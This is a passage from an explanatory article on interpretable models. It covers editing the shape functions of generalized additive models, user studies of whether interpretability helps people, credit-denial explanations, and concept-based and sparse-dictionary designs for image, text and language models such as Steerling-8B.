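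The values for the second and third bins are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their weighted average, (30 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.6)/90 = 0.7. This leaves the average contribution over all cases unchanged. The straight line raises that average slightly and erases the flat stretch.

A physician edited a model of sepsis in children that had been fitted to 26,564 patients. The curve for breathing rate had a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children who have asthma or bronchiolitis but not sepsis. The physician chose a monotonic edit instead of a straight line, which would have removed the plateau. For low blood pressure, where the curve implausibly fell, the physician kept the risk high even though some of the readings were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they might edit in the other direction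 for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

A builder can also require a curve to be monotonic during training. The other curves then adjust to the constraint, which may improve the fit, but the curve for a correlated feature may absorb the pattern the builder wanted to remove. Editing the curve after training avoids this because the other curves stay fixed.

#### Judging an edit

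Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an edit is right. In the pneumonia model, the risk fell sharply after age 100, and the team raised it to the level of slightly younger patients, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Among the 28 affected patients in the sample, the edited model wrongly flagged two more survivors as likely to die. GAM Changer also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. These figures don't measure whether the edit would save lives. Wang and colleagues planned to follow the sepsis model in a hospital, but their paper reports no patient outcomes.

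Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model disagreed about what to fix. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little. Five of the seven thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience with credit. Two of them raised the score anyway, one because they didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another kept the trend and smoothed out small bumps, while a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. Someone who edits a curve is partly making a policy decision, so the record of changes should include the reason for each one. The tool keeps such a record, and one participant pointed out that auditors could use it.

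### Do readers benefit?

Being able to read a model might help people predict its output, spot its mistakes or make better decisions. In experiments, the benefit has been clearest for predicting the model's output.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so differences between the groups could come only from how the model was presented.

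#### Predicting the output

Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw none. Transparency therefore helped only when there was little to take in, so showing users thirty curves may make a model harder for them to predict.

Curves are harder to read than two coefficients. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half used an EBM's plots and the rest used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The EBM group answered factual questions about the plots more accurately and with less mental effort. But across both groups, only 1.9% could accurately explain what the score axis of a single-feature plot meant, and 48% did not understand it at all. Many mistook the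 score for the prediction. Showing a worked conversion from log-odds to probability beside the plot would address that mistake.

*NeurCAM* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Tan and colleagues in which people preferred additive explanations to decision trees with a similar number of features. But people can prefer a format without reading it correctly.

#### Spotting mistakes

The housing experiments included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. Participants who saw that coefficient could have used it to catch the error, yet they corrected the price less than participants who saw a black-box model. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

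Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. It was also absent in the third experiment, where people gave their own estimates before they saw the model. A lender could easily adopt both remedies by flagging any applicant who has few similar cases in the training data, and asking the loan officer for a judgement before showing the score.

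Those participants were members of the public using a linear model, but data scientists with better tools also missed a lot. Kaur and colleagues planted problems in a census income dataset and its analysis, then watched 11 data scientists explore a model of the data with either an EBM or SHAP. They counted a problem as found if the person expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

| Problem | Found by |
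|---|---|
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |
| Age set to 38 for a tenth of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The false ages produced an obvious spike in the plot. One participant using the EBM saw it, couldn't explain it, and still concluded that it "makes sense". In the survey, some people saw plots with the feature names shuffled so that the least important features appeared to matter most. This lowered their confidence in the model, and EBM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. But few people in any group said they were suspicious, and the shuffling didn't significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. People with more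 machine-learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model.

Experience doesn't always make people better at reading plots, however. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave SHAP plots to 12 experts and 11 novices. The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. With so few people the gap could easily be chance, but the reading habits observed in the study may explain it. Novices studied every plot and risked relying on them too much, while experts skimmed them to test ideas they already had.

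#### Making better decisions

People estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better with any version of the model than without one. Showing them the coefficients did not improve their estimates further, and they followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box. On average, their estimates would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price.

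*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) tested EBM curves on 108 people with management experience. Each participant read a model of bike rentals and wrote five insights for a fictional rental company. Half received a model matched to their earlier ratings, and half received a random one from a set of 92 that predicted about equally well. Matching made no significant difference to the insights' scores, which averaged 1.82 out of 6 with matched models and 1.88 with random ones.

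Participants rated the models' usefulness at almost 6 out of 7. Rosenberger and colleagues take such ratings as a sign that people could work well with the curves. The insight scores are much less encouraging, and the researchers acknowledge that most insights only described the plots. The study had no group without curves, so it can't show whether the curves helped. The researchers also cite two meta-studies that found no gain in task performance from explanations.

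None of these experiments resembles the pneumonia review, in which specialists checked a model term by term for errors before anyone used it. The case for readable curves is stronger for that kind of review than when a busy doctor or loan officer sees plots with every prediction.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can do part of the review, because software can write out a curve as a list of intervals and heights. In the 2023 paper *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, by Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, the language model receives one curve at a time, so the whole additive model doesn't have to fit into a single prompt. The language model then summarises the curves, points out shapes that contradict general knowledge, and suggests causes and repairs.

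The paper supports this with examples from healthcare. They show that the approach can find real problems, but they don't measure how often it misses problems or raises false alarms. Famous cases such as the asthma pattern are a weak test because they may have been in the language model's training data. A builder can run a better test by planting errors in some curves, as Kaur and colleagues did with the age of 38, and leaving others untouched. The share of planted errors found and the number of false alarms roughly indicate how far to trust the reviewer on that kind of data.

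A language model can also produce a plausible medical explanation for a bump in a curve when the bump is only noise. The prompt should therefore include the number of cases behind each part of the curve and explain how the builder prepared the data.

### Reasons for a refused loan

For a single decision, the software can sort the terms by how much each one raised the score. In the United States, Regulation B gives refused credit applicants a right to the specific, principal reasons, and citing a low score isn't enough. The official commentary describes two ways to pick the reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed.

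The two methods can give different answers. The loan applicant from the first section had log-odds of default of −1.0, so a lender that refuses anyone above −1.4, a risk of about 20%, would refuse them. The averages for applicants who narrowly passed are invented.

| Term | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Credit history | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
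| Missed payments | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Total, with the constant of −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.4 | +0.4 |

The curves are centred, so the first column compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. By that comparison, missed payments are the main reason. If the lender instead compares the applicant with people who just passed, the main reason is income. Both are accurate, but the lender should pick one method and apply it to everyone.

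Two of the seven data scientists in the GAM Changer study had to remove counterintuitive patterns from their models because of the US notice requirement. One mentioned applicants who phone and ask for an immediate explanation.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula. The company has to explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data. A lender with an additive model therefore can't just send the equation, but it can use the equation to derive an accurate explanation.

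When a model has many terms, a short list of reasons may cover only a small part of the score. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest terms add up to 1.49 on the log-odds scale, which is only 30% of the patient's total of about 4.95 above the baseline. Four of the six count hospital stays over overlapping periods, such as the last 12 months and the last 6. Because these four repeat one fact, it is better to add them together and report "frequent hospital stays" once, with a contribution of 1.11.

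## Applying the approach to images and text

An income column means the same thing for every applicant, but a pixel or a word position has no fixed meaning. If a photographer moves the camera slightly, a pixel that showed a dog's nose shows its ear instead, so a curve for that pixel's brightness describes neither. Adding "Overall" to the start of a review moves every other word along by one position, so a curve for the fifth word has the same problem.

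An additive model for images or text needs features that are meaningful on their own. Usually a neural network computes these features and an interpretable model adds them up.

### Concepts chosen in advance

People can choose the features. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network predicts human-named concepts from the input, and a simple model uses those predictions to produce the answer. For photographs of birds, the concepts might be "red breast" and "hooked beak". The training data need labels for the concepts as well as the species.

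The 2022 paper on neural basis models, discussed in the section on fitting, also applied its model to image concepts such as the visible attributes of birds. A curve in such a model shows how the score for "robin" rises with the predicted probability of a red breast, but not why the network gave a particular photograph a red-breast probability of 0.9.

The list of concepts may also leave out something the task needs, such as a wing marking that separates two species. The model then either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in the concepts it does have, which researchers call concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the score is still arithmetically correct, but its name no longer describes everything the contribution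 depends on.

### Words and phrases as features

Text offers another kind of feature, since many words and short phrases mean roughly the same thing wherever they appear. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with Large Language Models during Training*, which Singh and colleagues published in 2023, uses a language model to turn each phrase $p$ into an embedding $e(p)$ that represents its meaning. The method adds up the embeddings and fits a linear model with weights $w$ to the total. Because the model is linear, the score splits back into one contribution per phrase:

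$$b_0 + w \cdot \sum_p e(p) = b_0 + \sum_p w \cdot e(p)$$

The language model reads each phrase on its own, so $w \cdot e(p)$ is a fixed number that the software can store in a lookup table. Here is an invented example for the review "The acting was not good", with a constant of zero:

| Phrase | acting | not | good | not good | all others | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (log-odds of a positive review) | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.2 | −2.1 | 0 | −1.3 |

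The sum corresponds to a 21% chance that the review is positive. The entry for "not good" plays the same role as a pair term in a GA2M. The model can also score a phrase that was not in its training reviews, because the language model can embed it.

Nobody can tell from the embedding of "not good" why it leads to −2.1, but a person can easily judge whether that number is sensible. A more serious limit is that the model ignores the wider context of a word, so "terrible" lowers the score of "I expected a terrible film and was wrong" just as it would in a bad review.

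### A sparse dictionary as the last layer

Without a list of concepts, the builder can try to extract features from the network itself. Single hidden units are usually poor candidates because, as Seet and colleagues describe, networks represent more features than they have units, so each unit takes part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts by rewriting a hidden layer's activations as a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero for any one input.

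Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, build such a dictionary into the model. They tested it on tables, but a dictionary can be attached to a hidden layer of an image or text network too. Training has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network. Call the activations of its last hidden layer $h$.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct $h$. It computes dictionary features $s = \max(0, Mh + b)$ and rebuilds the layer as $M^\top s$.
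3. Freeze both and retrain the output weights $W$ on the rebuilt layer.
4. Multiply the two remaining linear steps together, so that the output scores are $(WM^\top)s$.

Each output is then a weighted sum of dictionary features. The table gives macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) on five of the seven datasets, and the average number of dictionary features active per prediction.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost | Active features |
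|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 29 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |

Elhadri and colleagues describe XNNTab as only slightly below XGBoost on the forest data, which understates a gap of 0.064. The comparison also includes no EBM or other additive model with curves, so it doesn't show that XNNTab is the most accurate readable model for tables.

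At this point the features are exact but have no names. To name a feature, the method collects the training cases that activate it most strongly and searches for a short rule that describes them. For one spam feature, the rule is that "hp" is rare, dollar signs are present and the longest run of capitals exceeds 7.5. The search accepts only rules that match no cases outside the group, so the rules are precise but incomplete. This one covers 693 of the 2,240 messages that strongly activate the feature, or 31%. The feature also affects the scores of the other 69%, which don't satisfy the rule.

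The names also overlap. Seven of the 15 income features the paper lists have rules that require a large capital gain, with thresholds from 14,682 to 34,569. Someone with a gain of 40,000 may activate several of them, and a useful explanation would add them together, as with the repeated hospital stays in the readmission model.

Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but they acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and that some features have none. Images and text have no meaningful columns from which to build such rules, so someone has to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys methods that use a second language model to do this.

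### Language models that add up concepts

A language model generates text by scoring every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Several recent designs make that score a sum of terms that people can interpret. According to Madsen and colleagues, a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for a few narrow tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. PRISM, a 2026 model by Ley and colleagues, adds up learned prototypes instead of named concepts. Each prototype is tied to a group of similar training examples.

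The largest system of this kind that Madsen and colleagues discuss is their own Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, meaning that it fills in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing from left to right. Just before the output, it splits the network's hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{leftover}}$$

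Each $k_i$ is the strength of one of 33,732 named concepts, and $K_i$ is that concept's learned direction. The 101,196 unnamed concepts work the same way but have no labels in training. The last layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

#### How much the named concepts carry

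Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 87.6%, the share of the score's total magnitude that comes from concepts, both named and unnamed. This share is 7/8 if named concepts contribute +6, unnamed concepts +1 and the leftover +1. It is also 7/8 if named concepts contribute +1 and unnamed concepts +6, with the same leftover, although named concepts then make up only 1/8 of the score. Anyone judging the claim needs the share from named concepts alone.

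The model's form doesn't keep this share high. The leftover is whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, and the network can compute anything it could compute without the split. As in PiLiD, information can move from one part to another without changing a prediction. Madsen and colleagues discourage this with training penalties, including one on correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Their measure of that overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when they trained the model to follow instructions.

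#### What it costs in accuracy

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Madsen and colleagues point out that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparison models averaged 45.4%. The comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, so Steerling-8B is well behind current language models.

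These gaps don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in data, computing power and design. A fairer test compared smaller networks trained with and without the concept parts. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. That may be right, but the largest of these runs used about 250 times less computing power than Steerling-8B, and the estimates are imprecise. For diffusion models with concepts, the 90% interval for the lowest achievable loss runs from about 0.1 to 2.5.

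Another experiment removed the leftover, so every score had to come from concepts. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half its advantage over chance. This stricter version could still rely on unnamed concepts.

### The linear map for a single input

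Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and rewrites its calculation, as unwrapping does for a ReLU network. Language models multiply the outputs of units together, so they have no linear regions to list. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) addresses this by freezing one factor in each product at its value for a particular input.

Many language models use the Swish function, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At $x = 1$, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.731. Treating that number as a constant turns the function into $0.731x$, which gives the right output at 1 but not elsewhere:

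| $x$ | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.731 | 0.825 | 1.762 |
| Frozen at $x = 1$ | 0.731 | 0.804 | 1.462 |

Golden does the same with the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, and with the scaling factors between layers. What remains is one matrix $J_i$ per input token, and the model's final output vector is the sum of each matrix times its token's embedding:

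$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i$$

In models from several families, this sum reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million at standard 32-bit precision. Golden applied the method to models as large as Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters.

The map describes only one input, because a different input changes all the frozen values. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the formula holds throughout a region and its coefficients are the true slopes. Here the coefficients differ from the slopes even at the input the map describes. For Swish at 1, the coefficient is 0.73 but the slope is 0.93. Changing a word and running the model again is a simpler and more reliable way to find the effect of that change than using the map.

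Reproducing the output doesn't determine how much each input contributed, either. If a network multiplies $x_1 = 2$ by $x_2 = 3$, freezing the first factor gives the linear map $2x_2$, and freezing the second gives $3x_1$. Both equal 6, but the first map attributes the whole result to $x_2$ and the second attributes it to $x_1$.

The matrices are also too big to read directly. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million numbers per token. Golden finds that a few directions account for most of each matrix and translates those directions into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words include "bridge" and "Golden". They are useful for exploring what a model associates with a prompt, but they are again an interpretation that needs checking.

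### Checking the learned features

In every design that adds up features, a reader can trust the final sum. But a feature may not represent the concept it is named after, and an accurate prediction doesn't show that it does.

The obvious check is whether a feature detects its concept in new examples, but the score needs a baseline. Steerling-8B has a concept loss of 0.002 per concept. The software that labelled the training text assigns about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a typical passage, and guessing every concept at that average rate would also give a loss of about 0.002. For each concept, it is more informative to report how many occurrences the model finds and how many of its detections are false. People should label at least part of the test set, since otherwise a model that repeats the labelling software's errors would be marked correct.

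In a second check, people name a feature without seeing its official name. Madsen and colleagues showed nine people word lists for 100 concepts, each made up of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. Participants recognised a concept in 55% of responses and called the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the official names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

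That study supports the names in the concept library, but it doesn't test Steerling-8B, because the words came from the labelled text rather than the model's activations. To test Steerling-8B itself, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, so many concepts match their names only partly.

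Neither check rules out leakage. The builder can look for it by taking passages that are all clearly about sports and testing whether the strength of the "sports" concept still predicts the writer's gender. In a bottleneck model, the builder can also replace the predicted concepts with the correct labels. If accuracy falls sharply, the predictions probably carried information beyond what the concept names describe.

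Changing a feature and watching the output tests whether the model uses the feature as its name suggests. The immediate effect on a score follows from the arithmetic, so the useful test is on whole passages of generated text. When Madsen and colleagues strengthened 72 randomly chosen concepts, the target concept's presence in the text rose from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead gave a presence score of 0.91 but much better writing, which scored 1.59 for quality compared with 0.97 for the edited text. Extra training on such edits raised the edited text's scores to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality.

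Finally, the builder should retrain the dictionary from a different random start, as with the curves of a neural additive model. Madsen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues showing that sparse autoencoders trained from different starts learn different features, and that random autoencoders match trained ones on some common tests. A feature that appears in only one run may still help predict the outcome, but its name is a poor basis for explaining a decision.
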